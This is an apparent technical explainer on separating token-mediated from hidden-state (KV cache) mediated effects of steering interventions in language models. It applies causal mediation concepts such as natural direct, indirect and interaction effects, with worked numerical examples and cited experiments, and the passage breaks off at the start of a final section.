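# Separating token-mediated from hidden-state-mediated effects of interventions during text generation

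## How can a change at one step of generation reach later steps?

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's internal activations or stored states while it processes or generates text. To study how a model's behavior arises, researchers often intervene at a chosen step and compare the response with one from an undisturbed run.

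An intervention at the tenth token of an answer can change the two-hundredth token by two routes. In the token route, the intervention makes the model write a different eleventh token, and the later text changes as it would if a person had typed that token in. In the hidden-state route, the intervention alters numbers that the model stores for the tenth position and that later steps read directly. The two-hundredth token can then differ even if every token in between stays the same. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, call these the text channel and the hidden-state channel.

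Most interventions can affect later steps through both hidden states and generated tokens, and a changed ending looks the same whichever route produced it. The model may have carried an altered internal state through two hundred steps, or it may have been conditioning on the altered text it generated at the start. Which routes are possible depends on where in the network the intervention happens.

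### What survives from one step to the next

In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, Pakniyat (2026) writes out the whole computation in equations, using GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, as the running example. The model first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token of the text in a table with 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and the sum passes through the layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream.

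Each layer adds to the residual stream twice. Its attention sub-layer brings in information from other positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, then works on each position separately. For attention, the layer multiplies the normalised residual stream at every position by three fixed weight matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. To update position t, the layer takes the query of t, forms its inner product with the key of every position up to t, and turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

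oₜ = αₜ₁v₁ + αₜ₂v₂ + … + αₜₜvₜ

A causal mask gives every position after t a weight of zero, so information only ever flows forward along the text. (A real layer runs several such attention heads side by side, 12 of them in GPT-2 small.)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model samples a token from them. With greedy decoding, it picks the most probable token instead.

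The formula for oₜ uses the keys and values of all earlier positions, but only the current position's query, which enters through the attention weights. As *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, an implementation can therefore store those keys and values in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. A model fills the cache for the whole prompt in one parallel pass (prefill). During generation (decoding), it processes only the newest token at each step and appends one key and one value per head and layer. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache at 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers.

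After drawing a token, the model can discard that step's queries, attention weights and MLP activations. It keeps only the text, now one token longer, and the cache. If researchers intervene at one step and then switch the intervention off, it can therefore affect later steps only through the text or the cache.

### In an untouched model, the text fixes the cache

Separating the routes depends on the fact that, without an intervention, the cache holds only what one could compute from the text.

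Pakniyat proves this in two parts. First, appending a token never changes what the model computed at earlier positions. The vector entering the first layer at position i depends only on token i and its position, the causal mask gives later positions zero weight, and every other operation (normalisation, MLP, addition) treats each position separately. By induction over the layers, no position's computation depends on later tokens. Second, the new cache entries depend only on the existing cache and the incoming token. If the cache starts empty and the tokens are fed in order, the tokens and the model's weights therefore determine every entry in it.

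A token affects the cache in the same way whether the model drew it by luck, the model was nearly certain to draw it, or an experimenter typed it in. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) expresses this in terms of information, stating that all randomness in the cache comes from randomness in the tokens.

Experiments mostly support this. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) precomputed caches for passages of background text and loaded them in place of the text. Across 700 questions on two 8-billion-parameter models, every answer matched the one from the ordinary prompt. Qasim and colleagues deleted the cache and recomputed everything at each step. Over 30 greedily decoded tokens, all six models produced the same output as with the cache.

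The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, also compared generation with and without the cache, using three models and a set of school maths problems in the 16-bit number format FP16. Every pair of outputs diverged within 128 tokens, even under greedy decoding. The two procedures add the same numbers in different orders, so their rounding differs slightly, and eventually two nearly tied tokens swap ranks. These swaps disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. This result need not contradict the studies that found perfect agreement, since those looked at shorter outputs and ran different code. Still, anyone comparing two caches for the same text should build both by the same procedure and at the same precision, because they could otherwise mistake rounding differences for a hidden-state effect.

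After an intervention, the text alone no longer determines the cache. The cache also depends on what the experimenter did, so two runs with identical text can have different caches, including some that no text could produce. Pustovit claims this for caches with edited values but gives little argument for it. The claim is plausible because there are only finitely many texts of a given length, while an edit can be scaled continuously, so almost every edited cache matches no text.

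In an experiment described in *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers ran a finished first exchange of a conversation through a 64-layer Qwen model, adding a vector to layers 21 to 42 while the model built its cache. They then removed the vector, appended a question about whether anyone had injected something, and measured the probability of answers such as "yes" and "no". The words of the first exchange were the same with and without the injection, and the vector was no longer being added when the model answered, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache.

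Replay means running a given text through the model again to rebuild its cache, with the intervention on or off. Replay with the intervention off removes the hidden-state route. A person who copies the transcript of a steered conversation into a new session with an unsteered model does the same thing unintentionally.

### Tracing one steering vector

The most common intervention in this literature is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at chosen layers and positions without changing the weights. Researchers usually compute the vector by contrasting activations from two sets of text. Berg and Kaiser, for example, ran a model on short passages expressing states such as contentment and relief and on others expressing dread and frustration, then took the difference between the mean activations (after removing some directions along which activations also vary a lot in neutral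 text). Adding this vector pushes the model's activations toward those of the positive passages, and subtracting it pushes them the other way.

What changes if we add such a vector once to the residual stream of an N-layer model, at position t, just after layer L?

In the same step, layers L+1 to N process the altered vector, and the altered result reaches the unembedding. The token route begins there, with a change in the next token's probabilities.

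The step also writes keys and values for position t into the cache. Qasim and colleagues give equations showing that a layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream that enters it. Layers 1 to L compute theirs before the vector is added, so their entries for position t are unchanged. The entries for t in layers L+1 to N do change, and the hidden-state route begins with them. Entries for positions before t don't change in any layer, because of the causal mask.

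Now let the model draw the same token that it would have drawn anyway, and move on to position t+1 with the steering off. The token's embedding is the same as in the undisturbed run. So is everything layers 1 to L compute, since all the entries they read are intact. In layer L+1 the new position still gets its ordinary key and value, but its query meets the altered key and value at position t, and the output of attention comes out different. From layer L+2 upward, then, the new position writes altered entries of its own. The same reasoning applies to every later position. For a 12-layer model it works out like this:

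| Vector added at position t after layer | Altered cache entries at t | Altered cache entries at later positions, same tokens | Later next-token probabilities, same tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | layers 7–12 | layers 8–12 | can change |
| 10 | layers 11–12 | layer 12 | can change |
| 11 | layer 12 | none | can change |
| 12 | none | none | unchanged |

The bottom row is the important one. An edit after the last attention layer alters no cached entry, so all its later influence runs through tokens. If the model draws the token it would have drawn anyway, the edit vanishes without trace. (The edit doesn't have to come at the very end of the network for this to hold. Anywhere after the attention sub-layer of the last layer will do, including just before that layer's MLP.)

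Many experiments leave steering on for the whole response. Every steered position then has altered cache entries from layer L+1 up, and the vector also acts directly on the step being measured, an effect that passes through neither the generated tokens nor the cache. Careful experiments therefore turn steering off before measuring. In architectures where several layers share one set of keys and values, researchers have to count only the layers that compute their own. In most models, a vector added mid-network alters half the cache at its position, but only an experiment can show whether, and how much, this affects later positions.

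### Tokens work through hidden states too

Token-mediated effects also pass through hidden states, although the names of the routes can suggest otherwise. Once the model takes a sampled token as input, the token gets an embedding, a residual stream, and keys and values in every layer, and later positions attend to it like any other token. If an intervention makes the model open with "However", that word affects what follows entirely through hidden states.

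What separates the routes is whether the influence passed through the choice of a token. One can put it as a thought experiment: write down the text from the steered run and give it to an untouched copy of the model. The copy builds its own cache for that text, and whatever difference it still shows from a run on the unsteered text came by the token route. Whatever the original steered model does beyond that, with the same text in front of it, depends on cache entries that the text alone would not have produced. (The next section turns this into formal definitions of effects, where it also becomes clear that the two parts need not add up neatly.)

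A trace of an intervention in a model's later activations is therefore weak evidence for the hidden-state route. If steering made the model write a gloomy sentence, its later activations will reflect that sentence's gloom even if every cached entry is the same as the model would compute from the sentence without steering.

### An edit that can only work through tokens

The bottom row of the table describes an experiment from *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) wanted to know what reinforcement learning changes in a model that gets better at mathematics. They froze the model's weights and trained a single steering vector at one layer, rewarding correct answers, then repeated this for each of the other layers. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It, and tested on six maths benchmarks.

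In the Qwen model, the last-layer vector alone produced a surprisingly large gain, about half that of full fine-tuning. Mean accuracy over the six benchmarks was 14.3% for the untouched model under sampling, 29.4% with only the last-layer vector, and 43.8% after full fine-tuning.

By the layer rule, this vector cannot have left anything in the cache and could only shift token probabilities. To find out which tokens it affected, the researchers compared it with the unembedding directions of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The best match was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. They then measured how the vector changed token probabilities on 1,000 training prompts. "To" also had the largest increases, which were concentrated at the first token of the response.

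This suggested a simple check. Sinii and colleagues removed the vector, added "To" to the end of each prompt and let the unmodified model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points under both greedy decoding and sampling, which they report as about 75% of the vector's gain. Based on the benchmark averages under sampling, where the vector gained 15.1 points, the share is closer to 66 to 73%, which doesn't change the conclusion. A solution that starts with "To" tends to go on to state what needs to be done, and the model apparently has a much better chance of reaching the right answer from there.

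The whole effect, including the remaining quarter, is token-mediated because of where the vector is added. The vector was applied at every step, so it also influenced token choices after the first one. Any advantage it had over the prefix must come from those later choices or from "To" being generated on some prompts and not others. The prefix experiment shows how much of the token-mediated effect one token can produce.

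In Llama the pattern was similar but weaker. The last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap to full fine-tuning, and its highest cosine similarity with any token was 0.12. It mainly promoted the word "Step" at the first position. Prefixing "Step" also helped, and under greedy decoding it helped more than the vector did. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because a last-layer vector cannot be confined to the first position, so it also disturbs later steps, where it does not help.

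The researchers in the same paper also trained a vector inside the last layer, after its attention sub-layer and before its MLP, which is still too late to alter any cached entry. In Qwen this vector reached 38.8%, more than 80% of the gain from full fine-tuning. In Llama it reached 19.9%, a little over half of the gain (from a base of 11.7% to a fine-tuned 26.4%). So in these two models, changing only which tokens get written can produce much of reinforcement learning's gain on maths problems, while each token's cached states stay the same as the unmodified model would compute from the same text. That doesn't mean fine-tuning itself works this way, since vectors at many earlier layers did about as well, and those could also affect later steps through the cached states.

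### An edit that begins in the cache

At the opposite extreme, an intervention can change only what the model has stored and leave the current computation alone. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) use this approach, which they call cache steering, to get small models to reason step by step before they answer. They edit the cache once, after the model has read the prompt and before it has written anything.

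The edit starts from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same examples followed by the same question, but the positive prompt's examples include reasoning, while the negative prompt's give only the final answer. The researchers run each prompt through the model and record the key and value at the last token in every layer. They subtract the negative prompt's keys and values from the positive prompt's and average the differences over all the pairs. This gives two vectors per layer, Sᵏ for keys and Sᵛ for values, which roughly capture how seeing examples of reasoning changes the keys and values at a prompt's last position.

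To use them on a new question, they let the model process the prompt as usual. Then, at one position and in every layer, they replace the stored key K with K + cᵏSᵏ and the stored value V with V + cᵛSᵛ, where cᵏ and cᵛ set the strength of each change. Generation then proceeds normally.

The edit is meant for the cache entries at the last position in the prompt, which corresponds to the position from which the vectors were taken. But the pass that writes those entries also produces the probabilities for the first token of the response, so editing them afterward would be too late to affect that token. The method therefore appends a neutral token, such as a newline, and edits the entries for the position just before it. The model reads the edited entries while it processes the added token, so the edit can affect the first token of the response.

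Attention is a weighted sum of values, so adding cᵛSᵛ to the value at position p changes the output at a later position t by αₜₚcᵛSᵛ, where αₜₚ is the attention weight from t to p, provided the weights stay the same. A position that doesn't attend to p is unaffected. This dilution may partly explain why the value coefficient cᵛ can be large; the best results on one benchmark came with cᵛ around 6. Editing the key at p instead changes how much later positions attend to p, and because the weights sum to one, the weights on the other positions shift to compensate. However, *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding the same vector to every key in a head has no effect, because it shifts every score for a given query by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

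Cache steering, which makes a change at a single position before the first word of the answer, raised accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions in all six small and mid-sized models under greedy decoding. In Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. On the GSM8K maths problems it made little difference and slightly lowered two of the six scores. The clearest effect was on length. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models' answers were 74 to 160 tokens long without the edit and 225 to 329 tokens long with it.

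Belitsky and colleagues argue that their edit is more stable than ordinary steering because the stored entries are fixed, so nothing compounds across layers and steps. This is only partly right. The edited entries do stay fixed, and the vector isn't added again at each step, but each later position reads those entries. By the same reasoning as before, it then writes altered entries of its own from the second layer up, and still later positions read those.

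The effect also depends on which layers are edited. Pustovit found this with a related method that changes only the cached values, across a whole prefix, to make a model write more defensive code. In Qwen3-8B, editing the middle third of the layers had the full effect, while editing the last third had almost none. In Llama-3.1-8B, late edits had no effect. Late edits have few layers left in which to spread, which may partly explain these results, but it can't be the whole explanation because early edits have the most layers left and had less effect than middle ones. The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain because the outcome was a simple count of code patterns over 15 tasks.

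Cache steering changes no token of the prompt, so its effect on the first token of the response demonstrates the hidden-state route. The token route can also affect later tokens, because the edited cache changes the probabilities of the first token, and once the text differs, both the changed text and the changed cache influence what follows. Published examples show that the text can differ from the first word. When Belitsky and colleagues steered a small model toward reasoning by analogy, all its answers began with "Just like". In their three example science questions for Llama-3.2-1B, the unedited model always begins with "The correct answer is", and the edited model always begins with "To".

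Sinii and colleagues found the same word, "To", in a different model by training a vector that can't change the cache. Three examples are weak evidence, and "To" may just be a common way to begin an explanation. Still, an unedited Llama given the word "To" might produce much of the same long, stepwise answer. If so, most of the cache edit's effect would reach the end of the response through the first few words. The cache-editing paper compares its method with no intervention, a "think step by step" prompt and ordinary steering, but these comparisons can't settle the question because the text differs in all of them.

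## How are effects through the text and around it defined?

An intervention changes both the text and the cache, so comparing answers with and without it measures only the combined effect. Separating the two effects requires cases in which only the text changes or only the cache does, and a rule for combining the results.

Medical statisticians distinguished direct from indirect effects long before anyone steered a language model. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) retells an old example about a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, so the pill could increase a woman's risk along one path and reduce it along another by preventing pregnancy. Pregnancy here is a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome. The part of the pill's effect that runs through pregnancy is its indirect effect, and the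 rest is its direct effect.

With a steered language model, the steering is the treatment, the generated text is the mediator, and the outcome is whatever researchers measure later, such as the probability that the model picks option A over option B. The indirect effect passes through the generated tokens, and the direct effect passes through the hidden states. "Direct" here only means that the effect doesn't pass through the text, although it still passes through many cached keys and values.

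### Separating what the model writes from what it stores

Let a be 1 when the intervention is on and 0 when it is off. W(a) is the text the model generates with the intervention set to a. Y(a, w) is the outcome after the model has built its cache over the text w with the intervention set to a.

In an ordinary steered run, the steering influences both what the model writes and what it stores, so the outcome is Y(1, W(1)). (Replaying the steered text with the steering on rebuilds the same cache, apart from rounding.) In an ordinary unsteered run, the outcome is Y(0, W(0)). The total effect is the difference between their means:

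total effect = mean of Y(1, W(1)) − mean of Y(0, W(0))

The definition uses means because the model samples its text, and one prompt can lead to many different texts.

The two settings don't have to agree, though. Y(0, W(1)) is the outcome when an unsteered model processes the text that a steered model wrote. Y(1, W(0)) is the outcome when the text comes from an unsteered run but the model builds its cache with the steering on. Each of these differs from the ordinary unsteered run in only one respect, and comparing them with it gives the two natural effects:

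natural direct effect = mean of Y(1, W(0)) − mean of Y(0, W(0))

natural indirect effect = mean of Y(0, W(1)) − mean of Y(0, W(0))

With text as the mediator, the natural direct effect is the hidden-state-mediated effect, and the natural indirect effect is the token-mediated effect. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) introduced the idea, and statisticians who follow Robins and Greenland say "pure" where Pearl says "natural".

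Researchers can also choose a text w and compute Y(1, w) − Y(0, w), the controlled direct effect for that text. It can differ a lot from the natural direct effect. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when she is on the drug. Her natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the level she takes without the drug, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If a doctor gives her aspirin whether or not she takes the drug, the drug helps, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is positive.

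The same can happen with text. Suppose steering changes the cache in a way that affects the output only after the word "storm", and the unsteered model never writes "storm". The controlled direct effect for a text containing "storm" may be large while the natural direct effect is zero. Which effect is more useful depends on whether the question concerns that particular text or the texts the model writes without steering.

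The indirect effect, which passes through the text, has no controlled version, because fixing the text at any value blocks the token route and leaves the hidden-state route open. Pearl makes this point for causal models in general, and instead sets the mediator to the value it would have under treatment while leaving the treatment off. For a language model, that means replaying the steered text with the steering off.

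### A worked example

Suppose a model completes "The morning was" with either "bright" or "grey" and then chooses between options A and B. The steering is on while the model builds its cache and off when it chooses. Steering raises the probability of "bright" from 0.4 to 0.8. The probability of option A depends on both the word and the cache (all the numbers are invented):

| | After "bright" | After "grey" |
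| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered cache | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Steered cache | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The controlled direct effect is the difference between the two rows, which is 0.2 for "bright" and 0.1 for "grey". To get the mean outcome in each of the four cases, weight the entries in the relevant row by how often each word occurs:

| Text from | Cache | Calculation | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unsteered run | unsteered | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.42 |
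| steered run | unsteered | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.54 |
| unsteered run | steered | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.56 |
| steered run | steered | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.72 |

The total effect is 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30. The natural indirect effect is 0.54 − 0.42 = 0.12, and the natural direct effect is 0.56 − 0.42 = 0.14.

Pearl derives formulas for the last two numbers. The natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the unsteered model writes each text: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. For the natural indirect effect, the cache stays unsteered and only the word frequencies change. Steering moves 0.4 of probability from "grey" to "bright", and option A is 0.3 more likely after "bright" than after "grey", so the effect is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

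### Why the two effects don't add up

The natural effects sum to 0.26, which leaves 0.04 of the total unexplained. We can see why by turning an unsteered run into a steered one, one change at a time.

If we change the cache first, the mean goes from 0.42 to 0.56 and then to 0.72, so the cache contributes 0.14 and the text 0.16. If we change the text first, the mean goes from 0.42 to 0.54 and then to 0.72, so the text contributes 0.12 and the cache 0.18. In both cases, the contributions add up to the total effect of 0.30. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) gives both splits in general form but, confusingly, uses the names "natural direct effect" and "natural indirect effect" for the parts of both. The larger text contribution (0.16) is more specifically called the total indirect effect, and the larger cache contribution (0.18)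 is called the total direct effect.

The order can change whether the text accounts for most of the total effect. From the same four means, the text's share is 53% with the cache first and 40% with the text first.

VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, avoids having to choose by giving the leftover a term of its own:

total effect = natural direct effect + natural indirect effect + interaction

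The interaction combines all four means:

interaction = mean of Y(1, W(1)) − mean of Y(1, W(0)) − mean of Y(0, W(1)) + mean of Y(0, W(0))

In the example this is 0.72 − 0.56 − 0.54 + 0.42 = 0.04. It arises because the steered cache adds 0.2 to the probability of option A after "bright" but only 0.1 after "grey", and steering also raises the probability of "bright" by 0.4. Multiplying the extra 0.1 by 0.4 gives 0.04. This part of the effect needs both changes, so assigning it to either route alone is arbitrary. VanderWeele presents it as part of what researchers often take to be the indirect effect, but it fits equally well into the direct effect, so reporting all three terms is safer.

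Some practical questions clearly call for one order. Suppose someone copies the text of a steered conversation into a fresh, unsteered session. The mean there is 0.54, so 0.12 of the original 0.30 shift remains and 0.18 disappears. The amount of influence that rebuilding the cache could remove is therefore 0.18, even though the natural direct effect is only 0.14.

Pearl states the same relationship as a theorem, in which the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. In the reverse change, we start from the steered run and switch the cache back, which takes the mean from 0.72 to 0.54, an effect of −0.18. The total effect is therefore 0.12 − (−0.18) = 0.30. In a linear model, reversing a change flips the sign of its effect, so the two natural effects add up to the total. A language model isn't linear, so there is no reason to expect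 its natural effects to add up this way.

### Large, negative and disappearing interactions

Interaction can make up the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates certain proteins and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can affect the disease alone, so both natural effects are zero even though the drug works.

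A small direct effect does not show that the mediator would produce the effect by itself. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review, suggests the common reading that if the direct effect is small, one can take the mediator to capture most of the effect. In the drug example the direct effect is zero, but the proteins also achieve nothing by themselves. The language-model equivalent would be a steered word that has no influence on an unsteered model and a steered cache that has no influence without the word. A researcher who computed only the natural direct effect and found it to be zero would conclude that the text produces the effect, even though pasting the text into a fresh session would do nothing. So it's worth computing the natural indirect effect too, rather than inferring it by subtraction.

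The interaction can also be negative, if either route alone would be enough to produce the total effect. Suppose the steered text raises the mean from 0.42 to 0.72 with an unsteered cache, the steered cache does the same with unsteered text, and both together also give 0.72. Each natural effect then equals the total effect of 0.30, and the interaction is −0.30.

Parts of a model can compensate for one another. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) discusses a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name. Some of its attention heads copy the name, and backup heads take over if researchers disable those heads. When the researchers scored each group separately, the backup heads had a larger effect (0.74) than the primary heads (0.14). They then repeated the scoring while holding various later components at their original values, so that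 those components couldn't compensate. This time the primary heads had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60. Text and cache could mask each other's influence in the same way, for instance if steering makes a model write something cheerful and also leaves a cheerful state in the cache.

The interaction also depends on how one measures effects. Pearl uses differences but notes that ratios are possible. In the bright/grey example, the steered cache multiplies the probability of option A by 4/3 after either word, since 0.8/0.6 and 0.4/0.3 are equal. On a ratio scale, the interaction therefore disappears. The text multiplies the mean by about 1.29 and the cache multiplies it by about 1.33, in either order, and the product is the total ratio of 1.71.

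But the interaction comes back if we look at option B. The steered cache multiplies the probability of B by 0.5 after "bright" (from 0.4 to 0.2) and by about 0.86 after "grey" (from 0.7 to 0.6). Since A and B are the only options, this is the same behaviour measured by the probability of B instead of A. Differences don't have this problem, because every effect on B is the effect on A with its sign reversed, which is a good reason to use them for a choice between two options. The fact that an interaction can depend on how we measure the effect is also a reason not to treat a small one as evidence of a special mechanism that combines text and cache.

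VanderWeele later proposed a four-part version, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out. It divides the natural direct effect into a controlled direct effect at some reference value of the mediator and a remainder that depends on how far the mediator normally is from that value. For a mediator like smoking, zero cigarettes is an obvious reference, but text has no obvious equivalent. The natural direct effect of 0.14 splits into 0.10 and 0.04 if the reference is "grey", and into 0.20 and −0.06 if it is "bright". The three-part version needs no reference value, so it suits generated text better.

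### The objection that nobody can observe Y(1, W(0))

Natural effects are controversial in medicine. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, object that a quantity such as Y(1, W(0)) combines two states that can never occur together. It is a patient's outcome under treatment, with the mediator at the level it would have had without treatment. If the mediator is aspirin use, for example, nobody can find out how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without treatment. Statisticians call such a quantity a cross-world counterfactual.

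Pearl acknowledges that measuring the natural direct effect would require testing the same people twice, with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. Robins and Greenland show that even a randomized crossover trial, in which every patient receives both treatments in turn, can't separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. Such a trial produces Y(1, W(1)) and Y(0, W(0)) (0.72 and 0.42 in the example), but neither of the mixed outcomes.

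Naimi and colleagues also argue that natural effects are useless for policy. Women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and get more mammograms, so doctors detect more of their breast cancers. One might want to know how much of the increase in diagnoses comes from the extra screening, but no health programme could give untreated women the screening they would have had on hormone therapy, because nobody knows what that would have been. Naimi and colleagues recommend controlled direct effects instead, because a programme can set everyone's screening to a chosen level.

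This objection mostly doesn't apply to language models, though it is serious for people. Running a model doesn't change its weights, and each run can begin from the same prompt with an empty cache. A researcher can generate text with the steering off, save it, clear the cache, and feed the saved text back in with the steering on. This second run lets the researcher observe the outcome Y(1, W(0)).

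*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) gives a small example of mixing conditions in this way. The experimenters edited a model's activations just before it gave a numerical answer, and looked at cases where it wrote the digit 1 both with and without the edit. The edit could have changed only the cached entries for the position before the answer, in layers 30 to 35. The experimenters swapped these entries between the edited and unedited runs before the model processed the 1. Swapping all of them made each run produce exactly the other's next-token probabilities and continuation. Because the digit was the same in both runs, this gives a controlled direct effect for one text. A natural direct effect comes from making the same kind of comparison on texts drawn from the unsteered model and averaging the results.

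Naimi and colleagues anticipate that someone might answer their objection by imagining "deactivating" the link between treatment and mediator. They point out that whenever someone explains how to do this, they add a new variable to the causal diagram and set it to a chosen value, which turns the natural effect into a controlled effect in the larger diagram. They count this in favour of controlled effects. With a language model, however, the extra variable exists. One setting in the code determines whether steering is on while the model writes, and another determines whether it is on while the model builds the cache for the outcome. A researcher can set them independently, so the four means are the results of an ordinary two-by-two experiment.

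Part of the objection remains. In normal use, the two settings always agree, but a steered model that processes unsteered text may be given words it would almost never have written, and its response to them still counts toward the natural direct effect. Controlled direct effects wouldn't avoid this problem, because the researcher would have to choose the text. In the example, the effect is 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the word, and a response of a few hundred tokens has far too many possible texts for any one to be the obvious choice.

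### Why averages don't depend on how the two worlds are linked

In medicine, estimating natural effects requires an assumption about how a person's behaviour in one world relates to their outcome in the other. Pearl's version is that the outcome a patient would have under treatment, at any given level of the mediator, must be independent of the mediator level they would have without treatment, perhaps after adjusting for some background facts. This can easily fail, for example if sicker patients take more aspirin and also recover less often. Researchers can adjust for illness measured before treatment, but adjustment doesn't solve the problem if the treatment itself causes a side effect that influences both aspirin use and recovery. No experiment on people can test this assumption.

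For a language model, the only randomness left once we fix the prompt and the steering is in the sampling of tokens. If the outcome is the probability of option A, then Y(1, w) is just a number for each text w. It can't be correlated with which word the model happened to draw. If the outcome is a sampled choice, the program can draw a new random number for it, independent of the ones that produced the text. In either case:

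mean of Y(1, W(0)) = sum over all texts w of P(W(0) = w) × mean of Y(1, w)

This formula gives the 0.56 in the example. It can be computed from the frequency of each text in unsteered runs and the mean outcome for each text under a steered cache, without knowing what the steered model would have written in any particular unsteered run.

Suppose one random number between 0 and 1 determines the word in both conditions. The model writes "bright" if the number is below 0.4 without steering, or below 0.8 with steering. Steering then changes "grey" to "bright" in 40% of runs and never does the reverse. If each condition instead uses its own random number, the unsteered run has "grey" and the steered run has "bright" in 48% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 8%. The two accounts differ in what steering would have done to individual runs, but they give the same four means, because each mean involves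 only one of W(0) and W(1).

The randomness behind the text must be independent of the randomness behind the outcome. Suppose a script mistakenly resets its random seed between the two steps, so the same number determines both the word and the option. The model picks A whenever the number is below A's probability. Without steering, it writes "bright" when the number is below 0.4. Any such number is also below 0.6, A's probability after "bright", so the model always picks A. After "grey" the number is at least 0.4, which is above A's probability of 0.3, so the model never picks A. The mean is therefore 0.40 instead of 0.42. Working through the other three cases gives a total effect of 0.40, a natural indirect effect of 0.20 and a natural direct effect of zero, so the bug removes the hidden-state effect from the results even though the model is unchanged.

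Prompts need similar care. If an experiment uses many prompts, each one affects both what the model writes and which option it prefers, just as illness affects both aspirin use and recovery. The remedy is to replay each text after its own prompt, work out the effects for that prompt and only then average over prompts. This is Pearl's adjustment for background facts, with the advantage that the researcher knows the prompt exactly. (Getting the four means for long texts on a real model takes more work, and a response with many steps also raises the question of what counts as the mediator.)

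### "Indirect" usually means something else in this field

Mediation analysis is already common in research on language models, but the mediator is usually an internal component, such as a neuron or attention head, rather than the generated text. Vig and colleagues introduced the method to this field in 2020 to study gender bias, and most later work follows them. Researchers also call it activation patching, because they copy a component's activation from one run into another.

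Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used causal mediation analysis to find where models do arithmetic. They took pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers. They ran the first question through the model and stored the output of one attention or MLP module at one position. Then they ran the second question, replaced that module's output with the stored one, and measured how far the model's prediction moved toward the answer to the first question. They called this the module's indirect effect. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, MLP modules around layer 20 had a large indirect effect at the last token. The effect dropped sharply when the two questions had different numbers but the same result, which suggests that these modules contribute information about the result.

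In Stolfo and colleagues' design, the treatment is a change in the prompt, and the outcome is the probability of the next token. The model generates no tokens in between, so the effects they measure through the module and around it both occur in hidden states.

| | Studies of components | Text as mediator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment | usually a changed prompt | a change to activations or cached states |
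| Mediator | a neuron, head or module | the generated text |
| Indirect effect | through that component | through the sampled tokens |
| Direct effect | through everything else | through altered cached states |

The same pathway can be called direct or indirect, depending on the chosen mediator. If steering alters a cached key, and that key changes a later prediction while the tokens stay the same, the effect is indirect when the key is the mediator and direct when the text is. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) uses "indirect effect" for the contribution of a hidden state, which is nearly the reverse of what the term means when text is the mediator.

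A large indirect effect in a component study is therefore no evidence for the token route. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), researchers gave Gemma-2-27B puzzles in which it had to infer a country from a clue, such as a city, and then name that country's capital. They replaced the activations of two attention heads with those from a puzzle about a different country. At least 73% of the time, the other country's capital rose into the model's ten most likely answers, typically from a rank in the hundreds or thousands. This strong indirect effect through the two heads occurs before the model has written any of its answer.

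The names vary even among component studies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "natural indirect effect" for what VanderWeele calls the total indirect effect, and "pure indirect effect" for what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. In the bright/grey example, their formulas would give a natural indirect effect of 0.16 with the steered run as the starting case, whereas Pearl's definition gives 0.12.

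## Why is it misleading to compare only runs with the same or similar text?

Steered and unsteered runs sometimes contain the same word or sentence. Comparing what happens next in only those runs usually doesn't isolate the effect that comes through the cache, even though the text is the same, because the steering helped determine which runs ended up with that text.

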